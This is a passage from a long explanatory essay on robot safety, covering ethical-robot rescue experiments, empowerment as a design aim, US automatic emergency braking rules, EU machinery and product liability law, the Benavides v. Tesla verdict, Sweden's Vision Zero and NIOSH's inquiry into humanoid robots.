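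Committing to one rescue should prevent this kind of failure. Across the 33 runs, the robot saved 22 of 66 humans. If Winfield was right about the time available, it would have saved at least 33 by choosing one human at random in each run and continuing until that one was safe. It could still have gone on to the second whenever there was time.

But a robot that commits completely to rescuing one person can fail in a different way. That person may notice the hole and stop while the robot is still heading towards them, or three more people may walk into danger on the other side. A better rule would let the robot change course only for a large improvement, and somebody would have to decide how large. When the robot has time to reach only one of two people, no such rule can save both, and the robot breaks the inaction clause, read literally, by leaving the other. A workable version therefore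 has to excuse harm that the robot could not have prevented.

#### Humanoid robots and changing course

Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, tested the same idea with two NAO humanoids in an arena of 3 by 2.5 metres. One robot again played the human, and the other was the rescuer. Two tables marked possible destinations, and the researchers designated one as dangerous. The rescuer used the direction of the human's gaze to infer where it was going, then simulated the results of walking to either table or to points along the human's path.

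In the first of four experiments, with nobody in danger and no orders to follow, the rescuer avoided the dangerous table. In the second, the human ordered it to go there, and it went. In the third, the human walked towards the danger, and the rescuer stepped in the way, which brought it closer to the danger than the human was. In the fourth, the rescuer disobeyed an order until it had stopped the human, then carried the order out.

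The conditions were easy for the rescuer. The human moved at no more than 0.03 m/s, less than half the rescuer's top speed and about a fiftieth of normal walking pace. The rescuer re-evaluated its options about once a second, and in that time a person walking normally covers more than a metre.

The software also had a threshold to stop the robot from switching needlessly between options. It imposed its preferred option only when that option scored at least 0.2 more than the next best. This did not commit the robot to a rescue, because if two people were in equal danger, the best two options might score almost the same, and the robot might then carry on with its original errand. Vanderelst and Winfield tested only one endangered human at a time, so their experiments do not show whether the threshold would have helped in the 14 failed runs.

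#### Proving that the robot chooses the least bad option

Dennis and colleagues rewrote the consequence engine so that they could check it by *model checking*, in which one program works through every possible run of another. They gave the engine four abstract actions, each of which could have any combination of four bad outcomes, such as a human falling into the hole, making 65,536 cases. In every case, the engine avoided actions that it predicted would leave a human in the hole unless it predicted the same for all four actions.

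The researchers' test world was a grid of 25 squares with a hole in the centre, in which two humans each had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole at every step. They could not prove that no human would ever fall in. The robot always reached its own goal. The first human never fell in, but the second did with a probability of 71.9%, because the hole lay between that human and the robot.

Before anyone was in danger, the robot had moved to the far corner because that was closest to its goal, and from there it could not reach the second human in time. Each choice was correct given that the robot looked only one action ahead. To do better, it would have had to stay where it could reach both humans, even if this slowed its errand. A duty to rescue people therefore also affects where a robot may go when nobody needs rescuing.

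Dennis and Fisher report a later proof of the same kind for a robot that ranks its possible tasks by Asimov's laws. It established that the robot would choose a task that broke the Third Law only if every other available task broke the First or Second. They stress that the proof shows only that the program follows the ranking, and that people still have to judge whether the ranking is right. One way to judge is an "ethical Turing test", which *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) describes as comparing the machine's choice in a dilemma with an ethicist's.

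### Preserving people's options

Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani proposed replacing Asimov's laws with a single aim, *empowerment*, which means keeping open the things that people and robots are able to do. Their group at the University of Hertfordshire had worked on the idea since 2005. In information theory, an agent's empowerment is the most information that its actions can carry into what it later senses:

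E = max I(A; S)

- A is the agent's choice of actions.
- S is what its sensors register afterwards.
- I measures how much the first determines the second, in bits.
- The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions.

When actions have predictable effects, empowerment (E) is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results the agent can bring about. Someone who can reach eight places in a building has an empowerment of 3 bits. If a robot locks that person in a cupboard, they can reach only one place, and their empowerment falls to zero. Death also reduces it to zero.

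Salge explained in The Conversation how this could guide a robot. The robot would normally avoid pushing people, but it would push someone out of the way of a falling object, because a bruise limits a person's options less than being crushed. Unlike the robots in the film *I, Robot*, it would not confine people for their own safety. This partly answers the objection about risk, because the robot would let the climber keep the ropes.

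The results of using empowerment depend on how far ahead the robot looks. Opening the gate to a swimming pool gives a toddler more places to go in the next minute, but the child may drown a few minutes later. Empowerment also does not limit the robot's duty to prevent harm. A robot that has to preserve everybody's options would have as much reason to roam the world as one that has to prevent everybody's injuries, and it would still have to choose whom to help if two people were heading for a hole. Salge also acknowledged that it remained very difficult to make the method efficient enough for any robot and to ensure that it leads to good behaviour.

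### Automatic emergency braking

Engineers already build machines with narrow duties to prevent harm. Moor mentions devices that warn pilots when an aircraft is near the ground. The most widespread example that acts rather than warns is *automatic emergency braking*, which applies a car's brakes when a crash is imminent and the driver has braked too weakly or not at all. Its designers expect drivers to be inattentive at times. Uber had switched off such a system in the Volvo that killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018.

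In May 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, required new cars and light trucks to have automatic emergency braking by September 2029. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* estimated that the rule would save at least 362 lives and prevent or reduce 24,321 injuries a year. It cited insurance-industry research in which existing systems reduced front-to-rear crashes by 50% and crashes with pedestrians by 25 to 27%. About 90% of new light vehicles already had some form of automatic braking in 2022, but the manufacturers' voluntary commitment covered only low speeds, and most deaths happen at higher speeds.

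The rule gives the car a duty to act, with limits that the inaction clause lacks:

| | Inaction clause | US braking rule |
|---|---|---|
| Whom to protect | Every human being | Pedestrians ahead, and people in the car and the vehicle in front |
| Where and when | Anywhere, at any time | In the car's path, at 10 to 73 km/h for pedestrians and 10 to 145 km/h for vehicles |
| Which danger | Any harm | An imminent collision |
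| At what cost | Any, including the robot's destruction | Sudden braking, sometimes for a false alarm |

A car only has to monitor the road ahead, which its sensors do anyway, and take one action when it detects danger. Engineers can test whether it takes that action. The car does not have to look for people in trouble on the pavement or stop its driver from smoking.

#### The no-contact tests

In these tests, a car approaches a dummy vehicle or a pedestrian mannequin and must not touch it. The car travels at up to 100 km/h in some of the vehicle tests, and some of the pedestrian tests take place in the dark, when 77% of pedestrian deaths occur. Car makers asked NHTSA to allow contact at up to 10 km/h. NHTSA refused in its reply to their petitions (November 2024). It estimated that a pedestrian hit at under 5 mph (8 km/h) has a 75% chance of a minor injury and a 1% chance of a serious or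 worse one. It calculated that allowing low-speed contact would cause an additional 2,192 minor injuries, 31 moderate injuries, 3 serious injuries and one death each year.

NHTSA called hitting a person unacceptable at any speed, yet the duty to brake begins only above 10 km/h. Toyota and Volkswagen argued that this amounted to accepting slow contact. NHTSA answered that a car that has started braking should continue until the danger is over, but that starting to brake at very low speeds raises separate problems. Systems struggle in crowded car parks, some vehicles have to push objects, and a slow driver has more time to react. None of the systems it tested worked below 5 km/h. These reasons are sensible, but they concern what is feasible and don't make being hit at 9 km/h any less harmful to a pedestrian.

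The makers also wanted a car to pass if it avoided contact in, say, five runs out of seven, but NHTSA refused that too. A car that avoids contact in 95% of runs has a 99.6% chance of succeeding in at least five out of seven, but only a 70% chance of succeeding in all seven. Even a car that passes every test may hit someone on the road, where the pedestrian may be crouching or half hidden.

#### Braking for no reason

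The manufacturers' most important objection was that stricter tests would make cars brake when there is no danger. To avoid contact at high speed, a car has to brake earlier, when the other road user's movements are harder to predict. A pedestrian may stop at the kerb after the car has begun to brake. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the manufacturers' trade association, simulated a test in which a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstruction. The car had to respond within 0.35 seconds, and the Alliance argued that a driver behind it could not react that fast and would run into it.

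NHTSA agreed that existing systems produce false alarms and that nobody had enough data to measure how often, but it found no evidence that the rule would make them more frequent. It estimated the benefits at 17 to 21 times the costs, so false alarms would have to become much more harmful to outweigh the benefits. The rule includes two tests for false alarms, and NHTSA can order a recall if a model's false alarms are frequent enough to be dangerous. Manufacturers asked to fit a switch just for turning the system off, but NHTSA did not allow it.

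*The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) reports that John Bozzella, the Alliance's president, called the decision "disastrous" and said it would endlessly frustrate drivers. Weld and Etzioni predicted the same annoyance for a machine with a far broader duty. Such frustration also affects safety, since factory workers often find ways to disable protection that interrupts their work.

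#### The rule in late 2026

The Alliance challenged the rule in court in January 2025. The next month, the court put the case on hold while the new administration reviewed the rule. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline from 2029 to September 2031. Its press release is titled *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, but the extension is not final. The public has 60 days to comment after the proposal is officially published, and the 2029 deadline stands until NHTSA adopts a new one. Preliminary tests of 2025 models had found that cars still had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in poor light. NHTSA also asked for data on false braking, which it had lacked in 2024.

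Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the delay unnecessary and dangerous. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes the group's complaint that the same government was speeding up the approval of self-driving cars, which also rely on automatic braking. The dispute is about how well cars must brake and by when. Nearly all new cars already have some version of automatic emergency braking, and the makers who went to court sell it too.

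### Narrow duties for other robots

Designers can set similar limits for robots in factories and homes. The robot that trapped the die-casting operator in 1984 stalled against his body and kept pressing, and nobody came to help for at least ten minutes. A robot with a duty to stop pushing and sound an alarm whenever it stalled would not have needed any information about people. Each false alarm would have interrupted work only briefly.

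A care robot could have a duty to call for help when someone in the same room falls and does not get up. Calling is much safer than trying to catch the person, because a mistaken call injures nobody and the person can cancel it. The owner could also decide which rooms the robot may watch, accepting that it may miss a fall in an excluded room, such as the bathroom.

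## What law and safety standards require, and of whom

In 2009, two American engineers, Robin Murphy and David Woods, argued that Asimov's First Law puts the duty of safety on the wrong party. That rule makes the robot responsible for every injury, but a court treats a robot as a product and looks for the company that made or owns it. People hurt in an accident also want to know who set the machine up wrongly or who should have stopped it.

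Murphy and Woods proposed replacing the rule that a robot must never injure people with a rule for the people who deploy robots. Nobody may deploy a robot unless the robot and the people working with it, considered as one system, meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. They wanted developers to write a formal safety plan, fit a recorder like an aircraft's black box, and decide in advance what the robot does when it loses its radio signal. Developers can be sure that some fault will occur, though they cannot know which will come first.

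Their main reason was accountability. Someone who may have to explain a decision later has a motive to make it carefully, and a robot has no such motive. They also noticed that companies still blamed accidents on human error when the machine had been running by itself. In Ohio State University's *Want Responsible Robotics?* (2009), Woods called the usual view of robots "anti-people, pro-robot", because it holds that people make mistakes and robots will be a perfect version of us.

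Langman, Capicotto and colleagues (2021), in *Roboethics principles and policies in Europe and North America*, agreed that nobody can enforce a law without first settling who is responsible, but described the replacement laws as neither exhaustive nor specific. The new first law relies on other standards for its content. This works for a welding robot, which has detailed standards. But the main standard for humanoids that have to balance is unfinished, so a company could claim to meet the highest existing standards while meeting very few.

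*Principles of Robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2016) sets out five rules for the people who design, sell and use robots. A group of British researchers had agreed on the rules by 2010, at a meeting that two of the country's research councils organised. The second rule begins "Humans, not robots, are responsible agents", and the third treats robots as products that need the same safety processes as toys and household appliances. The fifth requires a way to find out who is responsible for any robot, perhaps through a register like the one for cars. Designer and user can share the fault, for example when a badly designed robot injures someone after its owner has modified it.

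### Why the robot still needs a rule

A legal duty on the company does not specify what the robot should do when someone steps in front of it. The people who deployed it may not be available to decide, and the software has to brake, swerve or carry on. Bristol Robotics Laboratory's *Robot Ethics* makes the strongest form of this argument, calling near-future systems such as driverless cars moral agents because they will have to make choices with ethical consequences.

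The reply shows that a robot needs some rule in its software, but that doesn't make the robot responsible for obeying it. A lift has a rule against moving with its doors open, and nobody blames the lift when the rule fails. Alan Winfield, who built the robots that tried to rescue each other from a virtual hole, also helped write the British principles, as one of 14 contributors. The two roles are consistent because people chose the rescuing robot's rule and would have to answer for the 14 runs in which it saved nobody.

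Responsibility is harder to assign when nobody chose the robot's behaviour directly, as when a robot learned it from examples. Boddington (2016), in *EPSRC principles of robotics*, a commentary on the British rules, warned that replacing human decisions with a robot's may change whom people hold responsible, and that existing law may need to develop. Unless the law specifies in advance who is responsible, the manufacturer can blame the training data, the employer can blame the manufacturer, and both can blame the worker.

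### European law on foreseeable mistakes

From 20 January 2027, the European Union's main safety law for industrial robots will be the Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023). Until then, manufacturers must follow a 2006 directive whose rules on human error are nearly the same.

The regulation requires manufacturers to include foreseeable misuse in their risk assessment and to design the machine to prevent abnormal use that would be dangerous. A requirement for control systems is stricter: "reasonably foreseeable human errors during operation shall not lead to hazardous situations". Manufacturers must also follow the usual order of protective measures, in which warnings and training come last.

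Several of the detailed requirements deal with the ways in which people have been hurt:

| Human behaviour | What the manufacturer must do |
|---|---|
| Workers bypass a guard that gets in their way | Make guards hard to bypass, and let people do essential work without removing them where possible |
| An operator stops watching a machine that usually works | Avoid giving people monitoring work that needs long concentration |
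| Someone reaches in after the machine has stopped | Allow an automatic restart only if it creates no hazardous situation |
| A technician works with the guard open | Make the machine move only while the technician holds a control, in reduced-risk conditions, and prevent anyone from setting it off by touching a sensor |

A robot that learns must also stay within its defined task and space, and neither it nor its operators may change its settings in a way that could create a hazard.

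These duties can also fall on companies that don't make robots. A company that builds a machine for its own use counts as a manufacturer, and several machines assembled to work as one can count as a single machine. If the die-casting company whose operator died in 1984 assembled its cell in Europe today, it would probably have a manufacturer's duties for the whole cell, including the gap beside the pole.

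#### An absolute aim and a limited duty

Under the regulation, protective measures must aim "to eliminate any risk" throughout the machine's foreseeable life. This aim is almost as absolute as the no-injury clause, but the manufacturer's duty is weaker. A manufacturer who cannot eliminate a hazard must minimise the risk. If the state of the art does not allow the manufacturer to meet a requirement, the machine must come as close to it as possible.

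Even the requirement about human errors has this limit. If no available sensor can detect a person lying under a conveyor, the manufacturer may still sell the robot after taking every other practicable measure and warning buyers about the danger. Once a suitable sensor exists, the same design may no longer be good enough for new machines, even if the regulation's text hasn't changed.

#### The 2026 amendment on artificial intelligence

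In July 2026, the European Union changed the rules for machines that use artificial intelligence for a safety function, such as detecting people. These machines were due to come directly under the high-risk rules of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission must now write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation instead, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the change should spare manufacturers from assessing the same component twice, but that its effect depends on what the Commission writes.

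Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, object on behalf of workers. They imagine a forklift whose automatic brake fails to detect the driver's colleague stepping out from behind some boxes. The driver gets no warning and has no record to help establish what went wrong. Ståhl and Romani argue that the companies that design, make and deploy the system must be responsible, and that voluntary standards cannot replace missing legal protection during the two-year wait.

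The wait is no longer than for other products, because the AI Act's own rules for safety components also start on 2 August 2028. Their point about records is harder to answer, because the Machinery Regulation gives the forklift driver no right to see them. A self-learning machine must keep data about its safety decisions for a year, but only so that the manufacturer can prove compliance when a national authority asks.

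### ISO 10218 and other standards

A law like this leaves many details open, such as how reliable a gate switch has to be. ISO 10218 supplies many of these details for industrial robots. Its 2025 edition has one part for companies that make robots and another for those that install them with tools, fences and other machines.

Following a safety standard is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it compulsory. In Europe, once the Commission has officially listed a standard, authorities assume that a machine built to it meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless someone shows otherwise. This is called a *presumption of conformity*. Courts elsewhere often treat such standards as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

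ISO 10218 requires designers to assess the risks, reduce them and give users information about those that remain. It does not set a target of zero injuries, and its numerical limits allow for some dangerous failures and some painful contact. The 2025 edition also divides robots into two classes, with less demanding reliability requirements for those that are light, weak and slow. This distinction would make no sense if the aim were to prevent every injury rather than to keep risk tolerable at a reasonable cost.

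### Employers and workers who break the rules

Employers in the EU have their own duties to assess the risks to their workers, consider those risks when choosing equipment, and adjust their precautions as circumstances change (Jarota, 2021, *Artificial intelligence and robotisation in the EU*).

The European Commission once argued that employers' duty to ensure safety was close to absolute. It took Britain to the EU's highest court because British law required employers to ensure safety only "so far as is reasonably practicable". Under that test, an employer can leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. In 2007 the court rejected the case, holding that the Commission had not shown that EU law made employers liable regardless of fault.

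A legislature can write a safety rule that a useful machine cannot satisfy, as Britain did in the Factories Act of 1937. The Act required employers to fence every dangerous part of a machine securely, even where this was impracticable. In *John Summers & Sons v Frost* (1955), a worker had injured his thumb on a grinding wheel whose guard had a gap where people held metal against the wheel. Closing the gap would have made the wheel useless, but the House of Lords decided that this was no defence. Factories kept using grinding wheels, and in 1970 the government issued regulations that allowed them to leave part of the wheel exposed.

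#### The American defence of employee misconduct

The United States has no federal safety regulation specifically for robots. OSHA relies on general rules about guarding machines and locking off their power, and on the *general duty clause*, which requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm.

In *National Realty* (1973), a federal appeals court decided that the general duty clause of the US Occupational Safety and Health Act covers only preventable hazards, although its wording sounds absolute. A foreman had died after riding on the outside of a loader, against company policy. The court said that Congress had meant the duty to be achievable, and that no employer could prevent every act of a reckless worker. It cancelled the penalty because the government had not shown what else the company could feasibly have done.

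Employers can now defend themselves by proving *unpreventable employee misconduct*. They generally have to show four things:

1. They had a work rule that would have prevented the violation.
2. They had communicated it properly to their workers.
3. They took steps to discover violations.
4. They enforced the rule when they found one.

The die-casting company could probably have shown the first two, since both the training course and the operator's colleagues had told him not to enter the running cell. The last two would have been harder to show, because fellow workers had seen him inside before, and an employer that checks for violations should have learned of it. Employers would also struggle with this defence wherever a superior knows about a bypassed guard. Half the respondents in the German survey of defeated safeguards said this had happened in their company.

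The defence is fair to an employer that has done everything it could, but it lets sufficiently strict rules partly replace physical safeguards such as fences. Because the employer must show that it enforced its rules, the defence encourages checking and discipline. Under the argument from human error, the law would instead encourage employers to change the machine so that a violation did no damage.

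### Who pays after an injury

An injured American worker usually receives compensation for medical bills and part of their lost wages, regardless of who was at fault. In return, the worker generally cannot sue the employer. This system, which most states have had for about a century, is already close to an absolute rule of liability. It pays for injuries caused by carelessness as readily as for others, but it has not stopped them. Researchers counted 1,076 robot injuries in Ohio using workers' compensation records.

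The worker may still sue the company that made the robot. Most American states apply *strict liability* to defective products. Under this rule, the victim has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A *design defect* affects every unit made to the same plan. To decide whether a design is defective, some courts ask whether the product was more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect, while others ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk.

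Suppose a driverless forklift restarts by itself when its sensor no longer detects an obstacle. Suppose also that requiring somebody to press a restart button would cost $2,000 per vehicle over its working life, including lost time, and prevent one death for every 2,000 vehicles. Each death prevented would then cost $4 million, and a court would probably find the design without the button defective. If the button prevented only one death for every 20,000 vehicles, each death prevented would cost $40 million, and the manufacturer would have a better chance of defending the design without it. At that rate, a maker of 20,000 forklifts without the button could expect one death, even if a court did not find the design defective. These figures are invented, and courts rarely calculate so openly.

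American courts differ on how far a warning protects the maker from liability. In its influential 1998 summary of product liability law, the American Law Institute favors a safer design over a warning wherever designers can reasonably remove the risk, because some users will not read the warning and others will forget it.

#### The new European directive

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put a new Product Liability Directive into national law. It will cover products that go on sale after that date, and it explicitly treats software as a product. Under the 1985 directive it replaces, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. The new directive keeps that test and also treats a product as defective if it does not provide the safety that the law requires. It also covers medically recognised psychological damage, so a manufacturer may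 have to pay compensation even when nobody is physically injured.

Courts judging a product have to consider its reasonably foreseeable use. The directive's introduction says this includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a lapse of concentration while using a machine. It also says that manufacturers cannot avoid liability just by listing every conceivable side effect.

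Two provisions should help people injured by complicated robots. If a victim presents a plausible case, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, which might include the decision records that the forklift driver could not see. If the robot failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of injury, the court presumes that it was defective. A manufacturer that breaches the Machinery Regulation by ignoring a foreseeable error therefore also weakens its position in a later compensation claim.

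The directive still limits what manufacturers must pay. They can usually escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although countries may remove this defence. A court may also reduce the compensation if the victim was partly at fault. If the manufacturer could have foreseen the victim's lapse, that helps to show that the robot was defective, but the lapse may still reduce the compensation.

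### Dividing the fault: Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign where the road ended, at about 60 miles per hour, and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the parked car, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

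McGee had settled with the victims before the trial. The plaintiffs claimed that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had done too little to make sure they kept watching. Tesla answered that McGee alone was to blame because he had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the automatic cruise control. It also said that no car of the time could have prevented the crash.

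In August 2025, the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It set the compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. In February 2026, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.

The jury could attribute the crash to both human error and design error. It found McGee mostly responsible because he looked away, and Tesla partly responsible because it sold a system with which drivers would foreseeably look away. Investigators had described the same combination after an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, but this jury also divided the fault by percentage and ordered Tesla to pay damages. Another jury might have chosen different percentages or cleared the company. In 2023, a California jury decided in Tesla's favour after another fatal crash that the victims' side blamed on Autopilot.

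How much a manufacturer must pay depends on the rules for dividing compensation as well as on each party's share of the fault. In Florida, each party normally pays only its own share. Under the new European directive, the manufacturer of a defective product owes a victim just as much when a third person was also at fault. A European court that found a car defective on the same facts could order its maker to pay all the compensation, leaving the maker to try to recover part of it from the driver. The European rule would protect bystanders better, since few drivers could pay two-thirds of $129 million.

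### Vision Zero on Swedish roads

The strongest public commitment to preventing deaths from human error concerns roads. In October 1997, Sweden's parliament adopted *Vision Zero*, the long-term goal that nobody should be killed or seriously injured in road traffic. It also changed who has to respond when people break the rules:

1. The designers of the road system, such as road authorities and car makers, are always ultimately responsible for how safe it is.
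2. Road users are responsible for following the rules.
3. If users fail to do so, through ignorance, unwillingness or inability, the designers must take further steps to prevent deaths and serious injuries.

Under the American misconduct defence, a worker's violation can release the employer from blame. Sweden's third principle has almost the opposite effect, because it requires the road's designers to do more when drivers break the rules. Drivers are still responsible too, and the police still fine them for speeding.

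Claes Tingvall, one of the policy's main architects, started from what the human body can survive. In a 1999 paper, he and Narelle Haworth matched the highest speed on each road to the worst crash that could happen there, assuming good cars:

| Crash that could happen | Highest speed |
|---|---|
| A car hits a pedestrian | 30 km/h |
| A car hits the side of another | 50 km/h |
| Two cars meet head-on | 70 km/h |
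| None of these | 100 km/h or more |

The method resembles the contact limits for collaborative robots. Engineers can either slow the traffic or prevent a type of crash, for example by putting a cable barrier between opposing lanes. Sweden installed these barriers on many rural roads, and deaths on those roads fell by roughly three-quarters. The barrier works regardless of why a driver drifts across the line, even if the driver is asleep.

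These speeds, like the robot limits, reduce the danger but don't remove it. Rosén and Sander (2009) estimated from German crash records that an adult pedestrian hit at 30 km/h has about a 1.5% chance of dying, compared with 8% at 50 km/h.

#### What the policy achieved

Sweden had 541 road deaths in 1997 and 204 in 2020, a fall of 62%, while its population grew. Its first interim target was to halve deaths by 2007, to about 270, but there were 471 that year. Progress has also slowed, and the number rose to 229 in 2023.

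Vision Zero did not cause the whole fall. Cars became safer everywhere, and Sweden stopped counting suicides as road deaths in 2010, which lowers the later figures. Between 1997 and 2019, road deaths fell by 59% in Sweden and by 51% in Great Britain, which had no national target of zero. The cable barriers are better evidence than the national totals because researchers could compare the same roads before and after the barriers were installed.

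Adopting the goal of zero traffic deaths does little by itself. Los Angeles announced in 2015 that it would eliminate traffic deaths by 2025, but more than 300 people died on its streets in 2023, well above the number when the effort began. Helsinki, where more than half the streets have a 30 km/h limit, had no traffic deaths in the year to July 2025. But luck matters over a single year in one city. A city that averages two deaths a year would have none in about one year out of seven, even if its streets never became safer.

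#### Critics on cost and attainability

The Norwegian road-safety researcher Rune Elvik argued in 1999 that seriously trying to eliminate road deaths could increase deaths overall. Once the cheapest measures are in place, each further death becomes more expensive to prevent. Money spent on preventing the last few deaths is not available for hospitals. The spending also lowers incomes, and people with lower incomes tend to die younger. His argument is sound for unlimited spending, but Sweden has never spent that way. Its road authorities still compare costs and benefits when they decide which barriers to build first.

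Rosencrantz, Edvardsson and Hansson argued in 2007, in *Vision Zero – Is it irrational?*, that a goal can be useful without being fully attainable if it guides and motivates people and they can tell whether they are getting closer. They were answering the objection that a goal nobody can reach is irrational. People can easily measure progress towards zero deaths by counting deaths. The goal also makes it harder for an authority to stop working on a dangerous junction on the grounds that its accident rate has reached the national average.

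A goal of zero deaths is very different from a rule that forbids any. The fall in Sweden's road deaths from 541 to 204 was a success under the goal, though it left more to do. An absolute rule would have made each of the 204 deaths in 2020 a breach of the law, and the only sure way to comply would have been to close the roads. Parliament did not make road authorities pay for every death or treat each one as an offence. The Machinery Regulation works in much the same way. It aims to eliminate all risk and imposes a duty to come as close to that as the state of the art allows.

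### What regulators still do not know about humanoid robots

A duty to come as close to zero as possible requires somebody to know what is possible. Regulators are still trying to find that out for humanoids. On 23 November 2026, NIOSH published a request for information on humanoid robots at work, with comments due by 22 February 2027.

Occupational Health & Safety's *NIOSH Asks for Input on Keeping Workers Safe Around Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes eight questions from NIOSH. The agency asks which tasks the robots could do, which hazards deserve the most attention, and how their risks and safety benefits compare with those of other robots. It also asks which design features and safety controls should come first, and which tests would show how safe the robots are in realistic working conditions. According to NIOSH, long experience with fixed industrial robots may not be enough to fully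 answer the questions raised by machines that walk, handle objects and change with software updates.

The request proposes no rules, and NIOSH could not make binding ones, because that is OSHA's job. NIOSH plans to work with employers on risk profiles for particular uses of robots, which could eventually supply some of the missing figures.

An American employer can put a humanoid to work beside its staff under the general duty clause. If the robot falls on someone, OSHA would have to show that the hazard was recognised and that the employer had a feasible way to reduce it. Recognition should be easy to show, since engineers have already written about falling humanoids. Showing that a feasible precaution existed could be difficult while there is no agreed way to test these robots, although the employer could always have kept people farther away.
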